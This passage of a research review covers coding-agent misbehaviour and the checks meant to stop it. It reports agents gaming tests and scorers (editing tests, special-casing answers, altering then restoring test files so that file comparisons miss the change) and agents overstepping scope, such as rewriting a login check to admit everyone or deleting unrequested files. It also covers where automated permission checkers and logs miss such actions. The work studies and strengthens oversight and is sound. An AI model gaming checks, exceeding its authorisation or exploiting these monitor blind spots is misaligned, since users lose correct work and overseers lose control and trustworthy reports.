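Atinafu and Cohen also ran two types of agent without a script. They prompted the agents to improve the score but did not suggest tampering. Across 240 episodes per model under each set of rules, the agents tried to alter the scorer in half the episodes. The log recorded no attempts to read held-out data. When the scorer was open, the edits raised reported scores well above the reference scores. Locking it reduced the share of compromised episodes from 50% to zero.

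Locking the scorer added 25 to 31% to the median running time. In control runs, where the agent made no edits, both locks together added only about 2%, so most of the added time seems to come from the extra scoring and checking that an active agent triggers.

### Five labels for the outcome

Comparing two scores isn't enough to show tampering, since they can differ for innocent reasons. Atinafu and Cohen combined the scores with the hash and the file log, and gave every episode one of five labels:

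| Label | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| No compromise | No sign of tampering or of reading held-out data |
| Evaluator tampering | The scoring script's hash changed, and the reported score no longer matches the reference |
| Train/test leakage | The training code read held-out data |
| Blocked by policy | The agent tried a forbidden action, and the access rules stopped it |
| Inconclusive | The two scores differ, but neither the hash nor the file log explains why |

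"Blocked by policy" is the most useful label for improving controls. An episode with a blocked attempt can end with the same legitimate score as one with no attempt, so without this label the results would not show the attempt.

The "inconclusive" label prevents false accusations of tampering. In the open workspace, the two scores disagreed in 7 of 120 control episodes with one model and 4 of 120 with the other, although the agent had changed nothing. Treating every mismatch as tampering would have given false-alarm rates of about 6% and 3%. With the labels, none of the 960 control episodes counted as a violation.

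The scheme gives each episode only one label, so the label can't show that a run both altered the scorer and read held-out data. That information is lost unless the researchers also report each action separately, as they did for the scripted attacks. In the open workspace, the agent can also edit the folder that contains the reference script, so the second score is fully trustworthy only when the scorer is locked.

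The 50% attempt rate is much weaker evidence than the effect of the lock. The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a version of Qwen with 7 billion, both far less capable than the models in commercial coding agents. Any change to the scoring script counted as an attempt, whatever the agent was trying to do, and some of the edits may have come from confusion about which file to improve.

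Two models of very different sizes also produced exactly the same rate, which is odd. The researchers pooled equal numbers of episodes from the two agent types, so if one type always edited the scorer and the other never did, the pooled rate would be 50% for any model. The figure would then reflect how the researchers built the agents more than any general tendency to tamper.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

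*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) identifies cheating without judging each case, by using programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. A *one-off* task changes one expected answer, so that a test might require 5 where the specification implies 4. A *conflicting* task adds a test that requires a different answer to the same input. No correct program can pass either version, so an agent that passes must have broken the specification. The prompt tells agents not to modify the tests, and to stop if they find a flawed one.

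The tasks came from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (103 short programming problems) and SWE-bench (349 repairs to real open-source software), and each task had both versions. On the one-off repairs, GPT-5 cheated on 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48% and OpenAI's o3 on 39%. On the conflicting repairs, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. The models cheated much less on the short problems, where GPT-5's rate was 2.9% on the one-off version.

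These rates include some cheating that isn't unauthorised modification. On the conflicting repairs, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and by Qwen3-Coder was editing the tests, which the prompt had forbidden. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, and often left the tests alone and changed their own program to produce the wrong answer. The agent was allowed to edit that program, so only the test edits were unauthorised modifications, though the user ends up with faulty software in both cases.

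Zhong and colleagues then varied access to the tests:

| Access to tests | Effect on cheating | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Readable and writable | High rates, as above | Normal performance |
| Read-only | Edited tests no longer help; other methods still work | Performance close to normal |
| Hidden | Close to zero | Lower performance on the ordinary tasks |

Hiding the tests makes debugging harder because programmers use tests to find out what is wrong with their code. Read-only access avoids most of this problem, and it helped particularly with Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. However, an agent can still read the expected answers and build them into its program.

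The researchers enforced "read-only" by restoring the original tests before scoring. As with the locked scorer in *RewardHackingAgents*, this removes the benefit of an edit but doesn't necessarily prevent the attempt. The cheating rate counts only runs that pass, so an agent that edits a test and then fails once the tests are restored isn't counted. A lower rate under read-only access is good evidence that the protection works, but it doesn't show that agents made fewer attempts.

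Giving agents an acceptable way to stop sometimes worked better than restricting access. When agents could flag a task for human attention and end the run, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting repairs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of honest performance. Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less. Allowing repeated submissions raised average honest performance from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating from 33% to 38%.

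Some of the benchmark's altered test files are also broken, and some do not compile. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that reused the tasks, left out 54 of 348 one-off repairs and 66 of 348 conflicting ones for this reason. The original quality check probably missed these because it looked for tasks that a correct solution failed, and a broken test file fails every solution. Repairing such a file would have counted as cheating. The prompt did forbid the repair, but most people would judge it less harshly than changing a valid test.

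### Newer models and small changes in wording

The 2025 rates are no longer a guide to current models. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran the short problems on three newer Claude models, with the test files left writable. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). In all 46 cases the final test file was intact and the agent had written its program to give a special answer to the faulty test, so a read-only lock would probably have prevented none of them.

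Adding one sentence to the prompt greatly reduced cheating. On the same 60 one-off tasks, Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times with the basic prompt, 6 times with an added notice that the session was recorded, and once with an added instruction not to special-case tests. It passed 28 or 29 of the 30 ordinary tasks with each prompt, so there was no sign that the additions made it much worse at honest work.

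Wording can also raise the cheating rate. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, on similar problems with two versions of the instructions, both of which forbade the cheat. Agents cheated in 4 of 68 runs when the instructions did not mention how the system accepted work, and in 30 of 68 when a sentence was added stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Zhong and colleagues had found an even larger effect on the conflicting short problems, where GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% as the prompt became stricter. A cheating rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and the same model may behave very differently in another product.

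### Ordinary requests with more than one way to finish

Most jobs that people give agents are possible to complete. Qu and colleagues built their overeager-agents benchmark from ordinary requests, such as the folder clean-up that put an old password backup at risk. In another scenario, the user asks the agent to make a failing test of an administrator's page pass. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrote the login check to let everyone through.

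The benchmark has 500 scenarios in 24 categories. To make sure that each one could separate careful agents from careless ones, the researchers defined cautious, moderate and overeager scripted behaviour. Let T be the set of forbidden actions that each script triggers. A scenario qualified only if:

T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(overeager), and T(cautious) ≠ T(overeager)

Less careful behaviour triggers at least as many forbidden actions as more careful behaviour, and the overeager script triggers at least one that the cautious script avoids. It must also be possible to complete the user's task without triggering any forbidden actions.

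The team tested four coding products with six language models, in 15 combinations and about 7,500 runs. They recorded shell commands and each product's own event stream through separate channels. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, while OpenHands, an open-source product, did so in 0.2 to 4.5%. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. All four products completed 70 to 75% of the tasks, so OpenHands' lower rate was not due to completing fewer tasks.

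Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to permission policy because they class OpenHands as a product that asks before continuing. But they ran it with confirmation prompts switched off, so human approval can't explain the result. Something else in the product may have made the model more careful, or the scoring rules may have missed more of what it did.

Two people reviewed 50 runs to check the rules. The rules had flagged all 19 runs that the reviewers judged overeager, plus six that the reviewers considered acceptable. Those six were all in one category with a faulty check, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high, at least for products that often triggered that check.

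### Removing the stated scope

The researchers also wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, which differed only in whether the prompt included a section stating what the user had and hadn't authorised. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it.

The second figure corresponds to 13 of the 76 scenarios, and in all 13 the agent behaved worse without the statement. If the statement made no difference, each of those changes would be equally likely to go in either direction. The probability of all 13 going the same way is:

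2 × (1/2)¹³ ≈ 0.0002

So chance is an unlikely explanation. The rate also rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.7.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The researchers chose these 76 scenarios by hand, and a repeat with MiniMax-M2.7 gave a rate of 6.6% without the statement, rather than 21.1%. In the full benchmark, where the prompt style, the number of files and other features also varied, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 11.8% of scenarios with an explicit boundary and 14.4% of those with none, a difference of only 2.6 percentage points.

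Stating a boundary changes what an experiment tests, because the agent can read the boundary instead of having to infer it. A low rate of unauthorised changes in such an experiment may therefore not carry over to the vague requests that people actually write. The same difference gives operators a reason to state the boundary, and researchers have tested separately whether doing so also helps permission checkers.

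### SNARE and the reversed ranking

The same seven researchers then built a second benchmark to search harder for failures. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines 24 categories of overeager action with five ways of expressing consent, from explicit permission through silence to explicit refusal, giving 120 groups of scenarios.

Their software chose what to run next by *Thompson sampling*, a method for spending more of a limited budget where it pays off. Each group *c* has two numbers, α_c and β_c, which both start at 1. If the agent oversteps in a scenario from that group, the software adds 1 to α_c, and otherwise it adds 1 to β_c. Before each round it draws a random value for every group:

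θ_c ~ Beta(α_c, β_c)

This distribution centres on the group's observed failure rate and is wider when the group has had few runs. The software picks the groups with the highest draws, so it usually picks those with many failures but can still pick a rarely tested group. For a given product and model, each of the 24 categories had to receive between 15 and 30 of the 500 runs.

The software also added one or two sources of pressure to each scenario, such as an urgent deadline, a bait file or the sentence "Feel free to clean up anything else". That sentence is questionable because it arguably widens what the user authorised, while the rules for judging the agent stay the same.

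Across 10,000 runs with four products and five models, agents overstepped in 1,951, or 19.51%. But OpenHands had gone from the best product to the worst:

| Product | Overeager rate in the first benchmark (three models) | Overeager rate in SNARE (five models) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.8–27.7% | 5.4–23.2% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4–13.5% | 6.4–25.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0–13.1% | 4.8–18.4% |
| OpenHands | 0.2–4.5% | 22.6–57.2% |

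A change in the scoring rules probably explains much of the difference. The first benchmark counted only forbidden actions that the researchers had listed in advance. SNARE also counted any file that the agent added or deleted without being asked. Under the listed rules alone, the average rate in SNARE mostly stayed between about 2% and 6%, so the new rule must account for most of the 19.51%.

Qu and colleagues argue that the earlier rules missed real violations, such as files written to unexpected places. They also accept that the new rule counts additions and deletions the user would have been happy with. If OpenHands tends to leave working files behind, much of its 57.2% could come from those files. The scenarios, the pressure and some of the model versions also changed, so we can't tell from the two benchmarks which product is safest. Both suggest, though, that the choice of product matters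 at least as much as the choice of model. In SNARE, the product accounted for 56% of the explained variation in rates and the model for 21%, with the rest depending on the combination of the two.

### What an attempt rate means when the task invites the attempt

The four experiments give the agent different reasons to overstep, and they count different things:

| Experiment | Can the agent finish the job within the rules? | What counts |
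|---|---|---|
| *RewardHackingAgents* | Yes, though perhaps with a low score | Any edit to the scorer, or a logged read of held-out data |
| *ImpossibleBench* | No; it can only stop and report the flaw | Passing the tests, by any method |
| Overeager-agents benchmark | Yes | An action on the list of forbidden ones |
| SNARE | Yes, but under added pressure | A listed action, or an unsolicited file added or deleted |

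Agents seem much less likely to tamper with tests when they can finish the task honestly, because an agent that can fix the real fault has much less reason to touch the test. In a repeat of the overeager-agents benchmark, the rate of test tampering was 1.4% in Codex CLI and zero in the other three products. In *ImpossibleBench*, where the tasks cannot be passed honestly, several models cheated on about half of the tasks or more. The two benchmarks used different models and prompts, so this is not a clean comparison.

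In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to impossible tasks for a related reason. An agent may conclude that the assignment is broken and openly repair it, which most people wouldn't call cheating. A pilot by Ghosh supports them. In 12 runs with a small model and no rule against editing tests, the agent edited the contradictory test in nine and said so in its report each time. When the prompt forbade edits and told the agent to report tests that couldn't all pass, the agent reported the problem in all 12. The objection is weaker against *ImpossibleBench*, where the prompt forbade changes to the tests. Under the definition used here, a disclosed edit is still unauthorised if the user has forbidden it.

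Phan and colleagues prefer tasks that look possible and contain a planted temptation, usually an answer file that the agent shouldn't read. Nine recent agents scored between 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok 4.7. Most of the forbidden actions were reads, so the scores don't measure how often agents change files. The researchers warn that a low score shows only that an agent ignored the temptations they planted.

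None of these figures is the share of everyday jobs in which an agent oversteps. That share depends on how common each situation is:

P(attempt) = Σ P(situation) × P(attempt | situation)

The benchmarks estimate the last term for situations that researchers selected because they expected trouble. Nobody has measured how often real jobs contain contradictory tests. If one in 100 did, and an agent cheated on 54% of those jobs, they would add 0.54 percentage points to the overall rate.

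For comparison, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* cites OpenAI's finding that in about 0.25% of its employees' real coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This is a stricter standard than deleting an unlisted file, so the figure doesn't contradict a rate of 19.51% in SNARE.

Elicited rates are still useful for testing a control, because testing at natural rates would take a very large number of runs. They are also reasonable for comparing two versions of a product on the same tasks, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many incidents a company will have next month.

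### Actions that never reach the log

An experiment that doesn't record all of an agent's actions can make the worse agent look safer. In a hypothetical example, agent A oversteps in 10% of its runs, always through shell commands. Agent B oversteps in 20%, but in three quarters of those runs it uses a built-in file editor instead. A researcher who logs only shell commands would report 10% for A and 5% for B, making B look safer even though it oversteps twice as often. The overeager-agents benchmark avoids this error by also recording the product's event stream.

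That second channel didn't cover everything. Nine of the 24 categories produced no violations, and Qu and colleagues suspect that some of those zeros reflect blind spots. In some scenarios, the agent could make the forbidden change on a remote service or in a program's temporary memory, which their recording didn't cover. In others, the agent only announced or proposed the action, which doesn't count under their definition.

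Ghosh found three runs in which Sonnet 5.5 altered a test file, ran the tests and then put the original back. File comparisons miss such temporary changes because the final files contain no trace of them. The changes appeared only in a log of every tool call, stored where the agent couldn't edit it.

The same doubt applies to the finding that unscripted agents in *RewardHackingAgents* never tried to read held-out data. Atinafu and Cohen logged file access from inside the main program, which they note can miss reads by any separate program it starts. They suggest recording at the operating-system level instead. For the overeager-agents benchmark, Qu and colleagues propose listing every place a scenario's actions could affect before including the scenario, so that gaps in the recording are found before anyone reports a count of zero.

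## Tests of human and automated approval before an action runs

Locking a file works when no task requires the agent to change it. Many other actions are fine in one task and unauthorised in the next, so they have to be approved case by case before they run. Users used to do this by clicking "approve" or "deny", but several companies now leave the decision to a second AI model. In tests, these automated checkers have let through anywhere from under 10% to over 90% of unauthorised or dangerous actions. Much of that range arises because testers differed on which actions a checker should stop.

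### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that people stop paying close attention when they have to click so often. Some users turned the prompts off. In March 2026 the company released auto mode, in which a language model makes the decision instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a safer alternative to having no prompts. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August. New interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*.

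In the March design, a proposed tool call goes through up to four steps:

1. The harness checks an allow-list. It immediately runs tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with commands that the user has approved in advance. It suspends very broad approvals, such as permission to run any shell command, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the checker.
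2. The harness runs file edits inside the project folder without a check.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. A language model answers with a single yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the call, the model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully first. The harness blocks the call only if this second stage also comes out against it.

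Most calls pass the fast filter, so Anthropic pays for the slower reasoning only when there is some sign of trouble.

Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in version control). The agent finds the branches on the shared server and proposes a command to delete every branch whose name matches a pattern. Because this is a shell command, it goes to the checker, which should block it because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic took this example from its log of real incidents.

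The checker compares each call with more than twenty block rules, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Examples of what the rules block |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Deleting cloud storage in bulk; sending internal data outside the company |
| Weakening security | Switching off logs; changing the agent's own permission settings |
| Trusting something without good reason | Running code from an unknown source; searching for passwords that happen to work |
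| Avoiding review or affecting other people | Releasing software to customers without review; changing jobs that the agent didn't create |

There are a few exceptions for harmless actions that technically match a rule, such as installing a software package that the project already lists.

When the checker blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. The job can usually continue, so a false block often requires only one more attempt. Under the rules in March, a run with no user present ended after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Such a run now continues without the blocked action, which is convenient for overnight jobs but removes a limit on how many attempts an unattended agent can make.

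Anthropic has tightened the second step since March. Edits to protected files now go to the checker even when the files are inside the project folder. Protected files include version control's own records and most of Claude Code's settings, but not ordinary test files. An agent can therefore no longer change its permission settings as freely as it changes ordinary code.

### What the checker doesn't receive

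The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes to the user, because the agent might argue for its own action, for example by insisting that a file is its own. Anthropic also removes tool outputs, because a web page or file can contain instructions that an attacker has planted, and the checker can't follow instructions it never receives.

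The drawback is that the checker has less information about the target. In the earlier "cancel my job" example, it can't determine who owns the job or whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation in return for better protection against planted instructions.

The company also tried giving the checker two other sets of inputs. The checker was worse at stopping overeager actions when it received the agent's messages and the tool outputs, perhaps because the longer record included more of the agent's own account of events. With only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

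As a middle way, the harness can collect some facts itself instead of relying on the agent's account. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now runs its own check for such work and passes the result to the checker.

### The March test and its 52 difficult cases

Anthropic tested the checker on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions that employees had either refused at the time or flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

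| | Real calls falsely blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, but it lets through more than twice as many overeager actions as the filter alone would. Most of the misses therefore come from the slower, more careful stage. This may well be a sensible tradeoff, since false blocks can easily outnumber correct ones when violations are rare.

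The 17% figure is quite uncertain because it comes from so few cases. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52. A standard way to calculate the range of plausible miss rates is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52 and n = 52, this gives a range of roughly 9% to 30% for the true miss rate.

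That range accounts for chance but not for how people found the cases. The set includes only actions that an employee objected to, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which might be harder for a checker to catch too. The employees all worked at an AI company, and other users may give vaguer instructions or work on different systems.

### Mistaking a related approval for consent

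In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of code changes awaiting review), and the agent then proposed a force-push, which overwrites the code's existing history on the server. The checker treated the related request as permission without establishing whether it covered the overwriting. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session.

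This error is hard to remove because the checker is supposed to take account of what the user says. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

*Ajar* (2026), a test of several defences for agents, suggests that auto mode gives more weight to the user's words than to the operator's. Researchers had Claude Code propose particular calls and recorded auto mode's verdicts. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing text that an operator supplies, but allowed every call they presented when the same instruction was in the user's message. Auto mode should allow what a user clearly asks for, but the same leniency does harm when the call differs slightly from the user's request.

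Anthropic's current configuration guide is more explicit about what counts as consent. It separates hard blocks, which nothing the user says can lift, from soft blocks, which the user can lift by describing the exact action. For example, a user can authorise a force-push by saying "force-push this branch", but "clean up the repo" is too general. An approval normally covers one action, so a second force-push would need a new approval.

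Users can also state limits, such as "don't push", and the checker should then block pushes until the user says otherwise. The checker finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost if the harness drops old messages when a conversation gets too long. For a limit that must hold, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule in the settings, which applies before the checker runs.

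### A dangerous command among routine requests

A checker that misses 17% of overeager actions could still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this. Through a research vendor, the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, but nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

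The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

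The testers and auto mode disagreed on 806 commands, and auto mode was right on 800 of them. Chance can't explain a difference that large. Adding the testers as a second check would have helped little. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also did worse in long sessions. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the group that reached 50 requests may have contained more careless people from the start, because testers who click quickly get through more requests. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to plant the dangerous command at a random point for each tester and count those who never reached it. It doesn't report having done this.

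The setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose and an approval had no consequences. But people often try harder when they know they are being evaluated, and most of the testers still approved the command. Data from real users also suggest that people approve requests out of habit. Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a larger job. Some of those rejections are surely about design rather than safety, but people seem to read more closely when the request is rare and the decision is substantial.

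Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, where it also reported that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The announcement doesn't list the 1,053 commands or explain who chose them. If the commands resembled the dangers in the block rules, the checker had an advantage. There is also no false-block rate for the same sessions to compare with the low miss rate.

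I'd be wrong to dismiss the experiment on these grounds, since a gap of 75 percentage points leaves plenty of room for bias.

However, the result supports only the conclusion that auto mode is much better than inattentive approval at stopping plainly dangerous commands. It doesn't show that auto mode beats a careful reviewer. Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for people who examine every action, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

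### AmPermBench

Independent researchers have tested auto mode on a harder kind of case, where the command looks routine but may have the wrong target. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for four ordinary tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target and how much is at stake. They range from clear ones, such as "Cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a", to vague ones, such as "the stale jobs could use attention".

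For every request, an answer key lists what the agent may change. The researchers ran Claude Code in auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another model used the key to label all 253 actions that would change something. A human checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Out of scope | Missed | Authorised | Falsely blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the checker | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
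| File edits inside the project folder | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

Of the 253 actions, 93 were file edits that skipped the checker. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files in the project folder, so an edit there could have the same effect as a command. Reviewing edits afterwards works better for source code than for a file that controls a running system. The exact share of edits depends on the set-up, because agents often edited files when they couldn't find the usual command, which would normally be available in a real company.

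The checker also raised the share of tasks that ended safely and successfully only slightly, from 29.7% to 32.8%. Most of the improvement came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the checker stopped some unauthorised restarts of live systems. It blocked more actions when more was at stake, which lowered its miss rate from 88.1% to 74.7% but raised its false-block rate from 9.2% to 34.8%.

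Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, whereas Anthropic collected overeager actions from employees' ordinary work.

### Three products and the rules nobody stated

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 requests through newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They counted only actions that reached each product's checker, so the results are more comparable to the 70.3% above than to the 81.0%.

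| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 46% | 37% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 20% | 31% |

The last two columns matter most, because a useful checker should block out-of-scope actions far more often than authorised ones. Claude Code's checker blocked out-of-scope actions only slightly more often, and the other two blocked a larger share of the authorised actions than of the out-of-scope ones. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the test gives no good evidence that any checker could tell the two groups apart.

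These figures don't reliably rank the checkers. Each checker judged its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's agent proposed only 24 that were out of scope, so the Wilson interval for its checker's miss rate runs from about 35% to 72%. When the checker judged the same 24 actions again, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

With a stronger model, misses rose from 77 to 82 for Codex and from 25 to 26 for Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused all second-stage requests and the product blocks an action if it gets no answer. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

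More information about the targets didn't help much either. In tests of ten model settings with one common checking procedure, the overall miss rate was 58% at first, 62% after the researchers added the tool outputs, and 59% after they then added details such as each target's owner.

The answer key explains this. **Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output.** A checker might learn that a file belongs to a colleague, but deleting it is unauthorised only if the user's permission is limited to the user's own files. Yang and colleagues' count suggests that much of the key depended on limits that the requests left out, although Ji and colleagues had described their key as a mechanical application of each request's limits.

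They then added one sentence to each request, stating the permitted environment, owner and part of the software. For example, a sentence might allow the agent to delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to the login component. The checkers judged the same recorded actions again:

| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
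|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The added sentence changed the agents' own behaviour even more. When each product reran all 128 tasks with it, none of the 384 runs contained an out-of-scope proposal. If the runs were independent, the true rate would be below about 0.8% with 95% confidence, but they share 128 tasks and only eight different scope statements, so the uncertainty is larger. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state also rose, from 25% to 94% in Claude Code, from 34% to 99% in Codex and from 21% to 49% in Qwen Code.

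### How 89% caught and 54% missed can both be true

Four tests of Claude Code's checker have now produced four very different miss rates:

| Test | What the checker should have stopped | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions to which employees objected | 17% | 0.4%, on separate calls |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 91 actions outside an answer key | 70% | 32% |
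| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, November | 24 actions outside an answer key | 54% | 37% |

The product changed between tests, but the type of action probably matters more. In August, the command itself was visibly dangerous. The software had also inserted it into an unrelated session, so the user had probably said nothing resembling consent. In November, the command to cancel a colleague's job looked just like the command to cancel the user's own, and the request usually didn't state that the difference mattered. A checker with good rules about dangerous commands can therefore do well on the August test and poorly on the November one.

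In everyday use, the miss rate would depend on the mixture. Let w be the share of bad actions that are plainly dangerous, and assume that the two test results carry over:

Miss rate = 0.11w + 0.54(1 − w)

The checker misses about 15% of bad actions if 90% of them are plainly dangerous, and about 50% if only 10% are. None of the four tests measured that share, so none gives the miss rate a particular company should expect.

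The gap is even wider for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes its checker as a separate agent that approves or denies actions at the edge of the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, the checker examines only requests to cross a boundary. OpenAI reports that it caught 90.3% of overeager actions, according to *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a guide to configuring the product, but Yang and colleagues found that it missed 93%.

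Their records show one way this can happen. Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. When the scope was stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually commenting that the action was small or reversible. That policy is defensible if the aim is to prevent serious damage, but the 16 approvals are errors if the aim is to keep the agent within its authority.

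### Is stated scope a remedy or a cue?

Stating the scope clearly reduces unauthorised actions in these tests, but researchers disagree about how to interpret the improvement. Yang and colleagues treat it mainly as a remedy, because the checkers and agents had lacked the rules they needed to do their jobs. Qu and colleagues found a similar effect in their overeager-agents benchmark but interpret it as a warning about measurement. They argue that when the prompt states the boundary, the agent only has to match its actions to the text and no longer has to infer the boundary itself.

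The second interpretation is somewhat plausible here because Yang and colleagues wrote their scope statements from the answer key. The checkers therefore received the same rules the researchers used to mark them. Real users will write statements that are incomplete or wrong, which the study didn't test.

False blocks of authorised actions fell in all three products when the scope was stated, so the checkers were not simply becoming more cautious at the mention of permissions. The statements gave conditions rather than lists of targets, so a checker still had to work out whether each target met them. The statement didn't help when the checker lacked the facts to do this. In the common procedure, some commands identified a job only by its number, and the miss rate for out-of-scope job cancellations was 55% with the original requests and 60% with the scope stated. It fell to 4% once the checker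 also received the tool outputs that showed whose job it was.

Anthropic's own test found that tool outputs made the checker worse, but Yang and colleagues found that they helped once the rules were explicit, which complicates Anthropic's decision to hide them. Both findings can be right, because information about a job's owner is useful only if there is a rule about owners. Passing on every output would still expose the checker to planted instructions. The harness might avoid most of that risk by looking up the owner itself, as it already does for unsaved work.

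For agents, the evidence is less direct. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji and colleagues varied the wording of 69 tasks while keeping the environment the same. When the request named the exact target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were fully correct, compared with 8.6% when the description of the target was vaguest. Agents acted in 64.0% of runs when the wording placed the job on a shared or live system, which ought to make them more careful, and in 65.5% otherwise. The missing information mattered much more than the hint of danger, which fits the idea of a remedy better than that of a cue. Even with a named target, about a third of the runs in which the agent acted went wrong in some way.

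A better test would leave out one of the three conditions, or state one incorrectly, and record what the agents do in cases the correct condition would have covered. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which Yang and colleagues mention, reports that when only the terms for the environment were clarified, agents still changed the wrong target in 40 to 49% of the runs in which they changed anything. Agents may therefore keep to the limits they are given without becoming any better at inferring the rest.

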